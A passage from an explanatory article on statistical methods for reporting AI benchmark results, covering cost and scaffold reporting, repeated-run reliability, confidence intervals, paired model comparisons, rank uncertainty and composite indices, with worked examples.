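The same problem affects Anthropic's figures for the Remote Labor Index. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that this benchmark gives agents real freelance projects and reports the share in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In the November table, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% "at high effort", Opus 5.5 scores 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8%. The other two models ran at their highest available effort, so Fable 5.2 doesn't owe its lead to a higher nominal setting, but a reader can't tell whether more effort would have raised or lowered its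 score. The table also omits the cost per project, which a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer would want to know.

A curve showing how score changes with cost is more useful than a single score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, plots score against cost per task and connects the points for one model at several reasoning levels. The lines typically flatten at higher reasoning levels. The scaffold can also add computation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the defining theme of the 2025 competition as the refinement loop, in which software repeatedly improves a program for each task.

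Agents with similar scores can cost very different amounts to run. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, yet their scores differed by only two points. Since both the model and the scaffold differed, this comparison doesn't show which one caused the extra cost.

Evaluators should report tokens as well as dollars. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, which made the same run much cheaper without making the agent more efficient. Discounts for reusing stored text also affect the dollar figure, and the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard leaves these discounts out.

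### Nine factors that multiply to 0.12

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices could compound. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, each of which multiplies the score by a factor below 1. The factors include 0.90 for reasoning, 0.88 for using a lower-tier model, 0.53 for the scaffold and 0.69 for tools. These four multiply to about 0.29, and all nine to about 0.12, which reduces the score from 80.8% to 9.9%.

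Small losses compound in the same way, so nine factors of 0.90 leave 39% of the original score. The 0.12 is calculated correctly, but it is not a measurement of how much poor testing lowers a model's score, because nobody ran the 9.9% configuration. Only three of the factors were measured directly on SWE-bench Verified, and the other six are estimates based on the nearest published comparisons.

The four factors above also mix changes in set-up with changes of model. The reasoning factor compares Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, the tier factor compares Opus 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the scaffold factor compares 3.7 Sonnet with 3.5 Sonnet. The tools factor compares 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the same scaffold. Some of the loss attributed to a poor set-up therefore comes from using an older model.

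Multiplying the factors also assumes that each has the same effect regardless of the others. Much of a scaffold's value comes from managing tools, so removing both the scaffold and the tools may reduce performance less than the two separate factors imply. More reasoning might partly make up for a weak scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge these problems and present the calculation as an illustration. A real estimate would require testing one fixed model with each feature on and off, separately and in combination.

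### Success once and success every time

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. Suppose Agents A and B each score 70% on 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 70 tasks, while Agent B has an independent 70% chance of solving each task in each run. Over five runs, A solves 70 tasks all five times, but B is expected to do so for only about 17 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). B's pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs, would be nearly 100%.

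Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent that consistently fails the same tasks is easier to use than one that fails unpredictably, because its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it. By this standard, an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time is not reliable at it, since the next attempt could fail. The researchers ran each task five times. They ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and ask evaluators not to present a single run as proof of reliable ability.

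One study of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The study describes these findings as preliminary, and it used few benchmarks. The models are also at least a year old, so the findings support the claim that accuracy and reliability can diverge more strongly than the claim that today's agents are unreliable.

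The reliability an agent needs depends on the job. A programmer who reviews every change can cope with an agent that fails one time in ten, but the same agent may be unsuitable for unsupervised work. The kind of failure also matters. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents book flights with the wrong credit card, and a benchmark gives that failure the same zero as giving up.

### When more tasks do not help

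In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues found that adding tasks to an evaluation, the usual way to make a ranking of models steadier, often has little effect. They analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks and measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean that the ranking depends less on the particular test conditions.

Reliability on the nine main benchmarks was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. These benchmarks are therefore good for ranking complete systems but often poor for ranking models across scaffolds.

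The reason is visible in their formula, here with simpler letters:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks, S is the corresponding variance for scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The evaluator uses t tasks and s scaffolds. As t grows, the terms with T and R shrink towards zero, but S/s does not change. If S equals M and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67. With four scaffolds, the limit is 0.80.

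In the actual data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks help when the main uncertainty is which tasks a model is given. Otherwise, the money is better spent on more scaffolds or, for a claim about agents' work in general, on more varied benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of tasks, reliability would be 0.75 with nine benchmarks, compared with 0.44 with one.

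The exact figures are less secure than the general point because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, very few for estimating how much scaffolds matter. For Online Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from different scaffolds was 0.151, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577.

### The minimum statement and trade secrets

For an invented test of Model A on 100 software tasks, a report would need at least the following, as well as the prompts and sampling settings:

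| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Name and version 2.3, with any changes |
| Tools and internet | Command line and file editor; no internet |
| Effort and limits | High effort; two hours and 3 million tokens per task; timeouts count as failures |
| Retries and fallback | One submission per run; no other model steps in |
| Human help | None after the start |
| Tasks | All 100; two that would not start count as failures |
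| Repeated runs | Five per task: 70% on average, and 52 tasks solved every time |
| Average use per attempt | 1.4 million tokens; $2.10 at prices on the run date |

Almost everything in the table can be reported without publishing the scaffold's code. Developers may reasonably want to keep that code secret, because its prompts and control logic can take months of work and a competitor could copy them in an afternoon. Snorkel AI's list gives the version, effort and cost of Codex runs without explaining how Codex works. An evaluator can also count the tokens an agent used, even if the developer does not disclose the budget behind "high effort".

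Withholding a scaffold's code makes it harder to tell how much of a score comes from the model. A developer could also publish a score from an open scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues' open-source harness accepts any agent with a simple Python interface, so it could run both scaffolds. The open one might understate what the model can do, as CORE-Agent did for Opus 4.5, but readers would see how much the private one adds.

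Another option is to let an outside organisation run the private system and confirm the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* separates results on semi-private test sets, which ARC Prize runs and verifies itself, from self-reported results on public ones. Confidential access takes time and requires trust on both sides. A developer that also refuses this can still publish its score, but it should claim only that its system achieved the result, since nobody else can check how much the model contributed.

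## The uncertainty of a single score

Even if Model A's report states the full protocol correctly, the 85.9% is uncertain, because another 198 questions of the same kind would probably have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate the standard error of such a score. The calculation treats the test's n questions as a random sample from a very large pool of possible questions. Model A's score is an estimate of the share of the whole pool it would answer correctly.

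### The formula, step by step

1. Give each question a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and call the average s. The variance is the average squared distance from s. A share s of the questions lie at a distance of 1 − s, and the remaining share, 1 − s, lie at a distance of s. The variance is therefore s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s², which simplifies to s(1 − s). For Model A it is 0.859 × 0.141, or 0.121.
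2. If the questions are independent, the variance of the total is n times the variance of one question. Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s(1 − s)/n.
3. The square root puts the result back on the scale of the score. For Model A, √(0.121/198) is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

Some tests give partial credit, so the scores can take values between 0 and 1. The general formula covers these as well:

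standard error = √( [Σ(sᵢ − s)² / (n − 1)] / n )

Here sᵢ is the score on question i. Using n − 1 instead of n corrects for measuring the distances from the sample's own average, but makes almost no difference with 198 questions.

Averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve, a result called the central limit theorem. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For Model A that is 4.85 points either way, or about 81.0% to 90.7%.

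The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so an evaluator needs four times as many questions to halve it. At Model A's accuracy, the standard error is 6.4 points on a 30-problem test such as AIME and 0.3 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions.

Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong version of the formula even for tests with partial credit, which tends to overstate the error. The report's intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow, for a different reason.

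### Questions that come in groups

The second step requires independent questions. A reading test usually has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences:

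clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s)(sⱼ − s) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the resulting standard error is larger than SE. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

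Suppose Model A's 198 questions were 99 pairs, and the model got both questions right in 85 pairs and both wrong in the other 14. The extra term then equals SE², so the variance doubles and the standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, the same as for a test of 99 independent questions.

Miller also measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
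|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage makes the standard error about three times as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The grouping hardly changes the error on RACE-H, which has far fewer questions per passage.

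The similarity of the questions in a group matters as much as their number. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 when results on the questions are unrelated and 1 when a model always gets them all right or all wrong. With m questions in each group, grouping multiplies the variance of the score by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compares ρ on two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic uses templates to produce many variants of each grade-school problem, and ρ was 0.74 for a small mathematics model. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. For coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, ρ was about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random raised the standard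 deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods need a fair number of groups. When Qiu tested intervals made by resampling whole groups, the nominal 95% intervals contained the right value 85% of the time with ten templates and only 53% of the time with two repositories. An evaluator with so few groups can estimate ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widen the ordinary interval to match. In Qiu's tests, this brought coverage for single-attempt scores on the concentrated samples back to between 93% and 98%, but it did not work well for pass@16.

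### Several answers to each question

Part of the variation comes from the model's own answers, which differ from run to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a set of 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this part of the variation:

variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

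B is the variance between questions, which arises because the model is more likely to succeed on some than on others. W is the average variance between answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. Raising K shrinks W/K towards zero but does not change B.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. B + W/K is 1/4 with one answer per question, 1/6 with two (a fall of one third), and 1/8 with four. It can't fall below 1/12 however many answers the evaluator collects, so extra answers can reduce the variance by at most two thirds, which would narrow the confidence interval by about 42%.

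Repeated runs may narrow the interval less on real benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. They estimated that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to remove. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

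New questions cost money, especially when experts have to write and check them. If they were free, adding them would always be better than repeating old ones. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer. Two or three runs are also enough for a rough estimate of B and W.

Evaluators often mistakenly treat repeated answers to the same question as independent. If an evaluator asks Model A each of the 198 questions five times, putting n = 990 into the right-or-wrong formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points. But the five answers to each question form a group, like questions about one passage. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of pooling made intervals about half as wide as they should be for claims about new problems. The evaluator should instead average the five answers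 to each question and put the 198 averages into the general formula.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written-out reasoning, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct letter, if the evaluator can see it. This removes W entirely, as an unlimited number of answers would, but it isn't possible when the model reasons before answering.

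### Why a lower temperature does not help

At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always repeats its answers, so a second run gives almost the same score. This doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions.

Miller shows this with a true-or-false test. At a temperature of 1, the model's chance of choosing correctly is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero, it always picks the answer it gives the higher probability, so it is always right on the half of the questions where its chance was above 50% and always wrong on the other half. W falls from 1/6 to 0, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total is 1/4 at either temperature, so lowering the temperature gains nothing. It also prevents the evaluator from reducing the variance toward 1/12 by sampling more answers, because the answers no longer differ.

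Lowering the temperature to zero can also change the score. If the chances of success run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the model averages 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at zero, because it now always succeeds on the three quarters of the questions where it was more likely to be right than wrong. The 75% correctly measures the model at zero, but most users will not run it at that temperature.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same trade-off in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang measured the variation in the score gap between pairs of models. Most of this variation came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from models giving different answers to the same question at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. An evaluator should therefore choose the temperature that suits the use being tested and reduce the error in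 other ways.

### Small tests and scores near 100%

The usual interval relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a test is small or nearly all the answers are right. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the interval runs from 85.4% to an impossible 104.6%. If it gets all 20 right, s(1 − s) is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to answer every such question correctly.

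A perfect score on 20 questions is quite likely even for a model that sometimes fails. If its true accuracy is 95%, it will get all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and each time the "95% confidence interval" will be a single point, 100%, which excludes the true accuracy.

The Wilson interval fixes this by working backwards. For each possible true accuracy θ, it takes the standard error that would apply if θ were correct, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), and keeps θ if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the highest and lowest such values gives, with z = 1.96:

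[ s + z²/(2n) ± z√( s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

A Bayesian interval does about as well. Before the test, the evaluator treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the evaluator reports the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Right answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
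|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the methods on simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every size. The paper also reports zero-width and impossible intervals in real results from a 20-task test of tool use and 15 AIME problems. In simulations with grouped questions, the clustered formula also failed on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage throughout.

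The bootstrap, a popular alternative, does not help here. It draws many new samples from the evaluator's own results and measures how much the average varies between them. If all 20 answers are right, every new sample also scores 100%, so the measured variation is zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against the bootstrap for tests of fewer than 100 items, based on simulations. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

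Miller recommends the usual formula, while Bowyer and colleagues tell evaluators to avoid it below a few hundred questions, but the choice makes little difference for Model A. Its Wilson interval is 80.3% to 90.0%, less than a percentage point lower at each end than the usual one. The difference would matter more for a stronger model, since the usual interval extends above 100% on this test once a model gets 195 answers right. Wilson is the safer default for independent right-or-wrong questions because it works in both cases and takes no extra work. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free software library that computes Wilson intervals, as well as intervals for grouped questions.

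### These 198 questions, or questions like them

NIST's February 2026 report, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which extends beyond that set. All the intervals so far are for generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy needs a different interval because the choice of questions is a source of error only for generalized accuracy.

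Suppose Model A always answers 160 of the 198 questions correctly, always fails 18, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its expected count is 170. If the claim is only about these 198 questions, only the 20 uncertain ones can change the score, and the standard error is √(20 × ¼)/198, or 1.1 points. If the claim is about similar questions, the standard error is 2.5 points.

| Standard error, in points | One answer per question | Ten answers | Unlimited answers |
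|---|---|---|---|
| On these 198 questions | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| On questions like them | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

An evaluator can't calculate the 1.1 from a single run, because the run could produce 170 right answers whether 20 questions were uncertain or none were. To calculate an interval for benchmark accuracy, the evaluator needs the model to answer at least some of the questions more than once.

NIST tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows GPQA-Diamond results for some of the models. The usual formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than necessary. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions, although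 comparing two models requires a separate calculation.

NIST also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which other fields have long used. In a typical version, the chance of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the method makes more assumptions. If the real difficulties form two clumps, with many trivial questions and many impossible ones, a bell curve is the wrong shape and the interval may be wrong too. NIST says the method offers some ways to check for such problems.

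The mixed models also provided information about the questions. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks had the same average score, about 83%, but their scores varied in different ways. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more between questions. They were less consistent on the same question when judging whether arguments were logically valid. An evaluator with extra money should probably add more questions to the table task and collect more answers per question on the logic task.

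NIST's analysis covers only right-or-wrong scores. As Arawjo points out, NIST acknowledges that standard, non-Bayesian methods are of limited use on very small benchmarks.

Statisticians disagree about how often the narrower claim is the right one. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers it the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. Wang thinks it is rarely appropriate unless the questions themselves are the goal, as in a driving test with published questions or an attempt on famous open problems. The intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, include only the variation between runs, so Wang calls them incorrect.

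Those intervals are fine for a claim about those particular tasks. Few readers want to know only that, so the wider interval should be the default, and a report that gives the narrower one should label it. For Model A, one line is enough: "85.9% (170 of 198), one answer per question, 95% Wilson interval for similar questions 80.3% to 90.0%, treating questions as independent." If the questions come in groups, Miller would add the number of groups. None of these intervals accounts for grading errors.

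### Nobody drew the questions at random

The wider interval assumes that the questions were drawn at random, which they almost never are. Benchmark makers write questions or collect them from exams and websites, then throw out the ones they consider too easy or unclear. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items were easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

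This is a serious objection, and some researchers who calculate these intervals accept it. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 newest public problems from a programming website (and later dropped one), so they had every problem from one period rather than a random sample. They call the wider reading of their results "an idealisation" and report the narrower one beside it. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the agents on a leaderboard. The results can't support claims about future entries without a list of the population to draw from or a good reason to treat its members as interchangeable.

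But dropping the assumption removes the statistical basis for any claim beyond the 198 questions. It doesn't make 85.9% a more precise estimate of performance on other questions. Someone who rejects the wider interval for this reason would also have to give up the claim that Model A gets about 86% of science questions right.

A better response is to keep the interval but claim less about the population it represents. The interval roughly indicates how much the score might have changed if the same people had produced another set of questions in the same way. It does not account for how those people's choices differ from science in general. All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Python projects, so a standard error calculated from them cannot show how an agent would do in another programming language. The true uncertainty about a broad claim is therefore usually larger than the interval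 suggests. Occasionally the formula slightly overstates the uncertainty, because deliberately balancing topics gives a steadier score than drawing questions at random. In Qiu's study, spreading 40 coding tasks evenly over eight repositories gave a standard deviation 4% smaller than choosing them at random.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they selected benchmark problems and, if the selection wasn't random, to discuss how that affects their conclusions. For Model A, the justification might be two sentences on who wrote the questions and which ones they rejected. An evaluator would learn more about how far the 85.9% holds for science questions in general by running a second test, written by different people, than by refining the interval around the first score.

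## Comparing two models

Model B answered 160 of the 198 questions correctly, and its 95% interval runs from about 75% to 86%. Model A's runs from about 81% to 91%. An overlap like this doesn't show that there is no real difference between the models. The intervals overlap whenever the gap between the scores is smaller than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), where SE is the standard error of each score. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is always smaller than SE_A + SE_B. When the two standard errors are equal, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is enough to rule out zero, but the intervals still overlap until the gap reaches 3.9.

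It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two models' scores than to compare their separate intervals. Since both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can calculate this interval from the score differences on each question.

### Model A and Model B, item by item

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| A wrong | 10 | 18 | 28 |
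| Total | 160 | 38 | 198 |

The gap between the two scores is 10/198, or 5.1 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2.48² + 2.80²) = 3.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.3 to +12.4 points.

For the paired calculation, give each question a difference: +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 if they did equally well. With b questions that only A got right, c that only B got right, and n in total:

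standard error of the gap = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

The standard error here is √((30/198 − 0.0505²)/198), or 2.7 points, and the interval runs from about −0.3 to +10.4 points. The result favours Model A, but the interval narrowly includes zero, so the models could be equally good.

Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both models. Miller shows this with the variance of the difference:

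Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. If A's and B's successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 137 questions, but both were right on 150. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. The paired calculation removes this shared variation, which the separate calculation counts as uncertainty about the gap.

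The saving can be large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons between small open models and found that pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose own sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

The answer depends on how much the models' correct answers overlap, as well as on the two totals. Suppose both models were right on 158 questions, only A on 12, only B on 2 and neither on 26. The scores are still 170 and 160, but the standard error is now 1.9 points and the interval runs from +1.4 to +8.7, which excludes zero.

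McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If A and B were equally good, each of the 30 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split of 20 to 10 or wider would happen about 10% of the time. That probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 5%. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two sides of the split. With 20 and 10, it gives 2.7, short of the 3.84 needed for significance.

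### How small a gap a test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it will find a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. The number of items needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / gap²

Detecting an accuracy gap of δ between two models tested on the same items takes about (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/δ² items, where d is the share of items on which the models disagree. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With 15% disagreement, detecting a 2-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.15/0.02², or roughly 2,900 items. A 1-point gap takes four times as many.

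The same formula can be solved for the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect. If the two models disagree on 15% of items, that gap is 4.9 points on 500 items, 7.7 on 198 and 11.5 on 89. If Model A really is five points better than Model B, a 198-item test will show it less than half the time.

Many published gaps are much smaller. In a June table from R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scores 82.7%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about one and a half tasks. Averaging repeated attempts would make the test more sensitive, but hardly enough to rank these three models. GPT-5.5 also ran in a different scaffold, Codex.

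Collecting several answers to each question helps most when models answer the same question inconsistently. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap between two models from about 13 points to 7.5.

"No significant difference" therefore means little on a small test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing video frames for a model on 200 questions. Each was right on 17 or 18 questions that the other got wrong, but the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of 8.3 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller difference.

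A significant result on a small test can also overstate the gap between two models. If the test has 198 questions and exactly one model is right on 15% of them, the measured gap has to reach about 5.4 percentage points to be significant. If the true gap is 2 points, any significant result in the right direction will be more than double the true gap.

Benchmark makers can calculate and publish these limits. *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark in twelve languages, reports that it can detect differences as small as 3.6 points among its top five systems, using a stricter 1% false-alarm rate. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, below that limit. With about 26 items per language, even a 25-point gap could go undetected, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

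### Many models and many benchmarks

Each comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally good. Over 20 independent comparisons of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A leaderboard of ten models has 45 pairs to compare.

Suppose an evaluator compares A and B on five benchmarks and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. Four are below 0.05. There are three common corrections:

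- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Only 0.004 is below 0.01, so one difference is significant.
- Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first two pass, but 0.020 is above 0.05/3. Like Bonferroni, this keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, and it never finds fewer differences.
- Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it accepts. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its position in the order times 0.05/5, and accepts everything up to it. Here that is 0.030, which is below 0.04, so four differences are significant.

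Holm is suitable when a single false claim would do damage, as in an announcement that one model beats another. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for screening many results before a closer look. Either way, the correction should cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the report. (A developer that tests many private variants and publishes only the best creates a related problem.)

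These corrections make small gaps harder to establish. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the test has too few items to detect it with 80% power. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of up to 2 points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. Correcting for all 40 comparisons roughly doubled the number of items needed and raised the number of unresolved gaps to 14.

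Even a very large test can fail to show which of two neighbouring models on a leaderboard is better. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found this to be true of four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, and of six after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that would normally take only 432 questions to detect. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and allowing for that raised the number of questions needed to 13,621.

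### Uncertainty in a rank

A rank needs its own interval, because a small change in score can move a model several places or none. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, calculate this interval from paired tests with Holm's correction. The best rank in a model's interval is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. If two of ten models are significantly better than Model A and five are significantly worse, its interval is 3 to 5.

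An interval can have 95% coverage for one model chosen in advance or for all the models at once. The second kind is wider and is the right choice when readers will pick out the winner after seeing the table.

The result also depends on what the evaluator treats as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had one clear rank. When they treated the subjects as the sample, to account for how the models might do on other subjects, the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. With enough data, a test will also find differences too small to matter. When they counted only differences of more than 2 points, the clear ranking disappeared even with every answer treated separately.

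For readers who only want to know which models are among the best, *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) proposes three labels: certainly in the top group, certainly outside it, and unresolved. These labels are probably easier to use than a column of rank intervals.

### Uncertainty in a composite index

A composite index is a weighted average of several benchmark scores. If the benchmarks have separate items, its standard error is:

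standard error of the index = √( Σ wₖ² × SEₖ² )

Here wₖ is the weight of benchmark k and SEₖ is the standard error of its score. Benchmarks with few items and large weights contribute most to the index's standard error. In version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, four coding and science tests with 132, 66, 70 and 40 tasks carry half the weight. For a model that scores about 50% on each, these four alone give the index a standard error of about 1.5 points, ignoring the modest reduction from repeated attempts. If two such models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between them also has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a lead of less than 3 points could easily be due to chance.

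Leaderboards rank models on much smaller differences. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores from an earlier version of the index, in which the models in third to sixth place were within 0.7 points of one another. Some conclusions don't depend on such small gaps. In August 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B was one point behind two models many times its size, and called the small model "truly astonishing" (Willison, 2026). An error of two or three points would hardly change that judgment.

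A composite can also hide components on which the lower-ranked model did better. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a 7-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a separate index of coding agents. Astra led by 56% to 37% on one component and 62% to 54% on another, but trailed by 68% to 72% on the third, DeepSWE. DeepSWE would need more than three quarters of the weight to reverse the overall order, so this lead doesn't depend much on the weights. A report on any composite should include the component scores, an interval, and whether reasonable changes to the weights would change the order.

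### When only two averages are available

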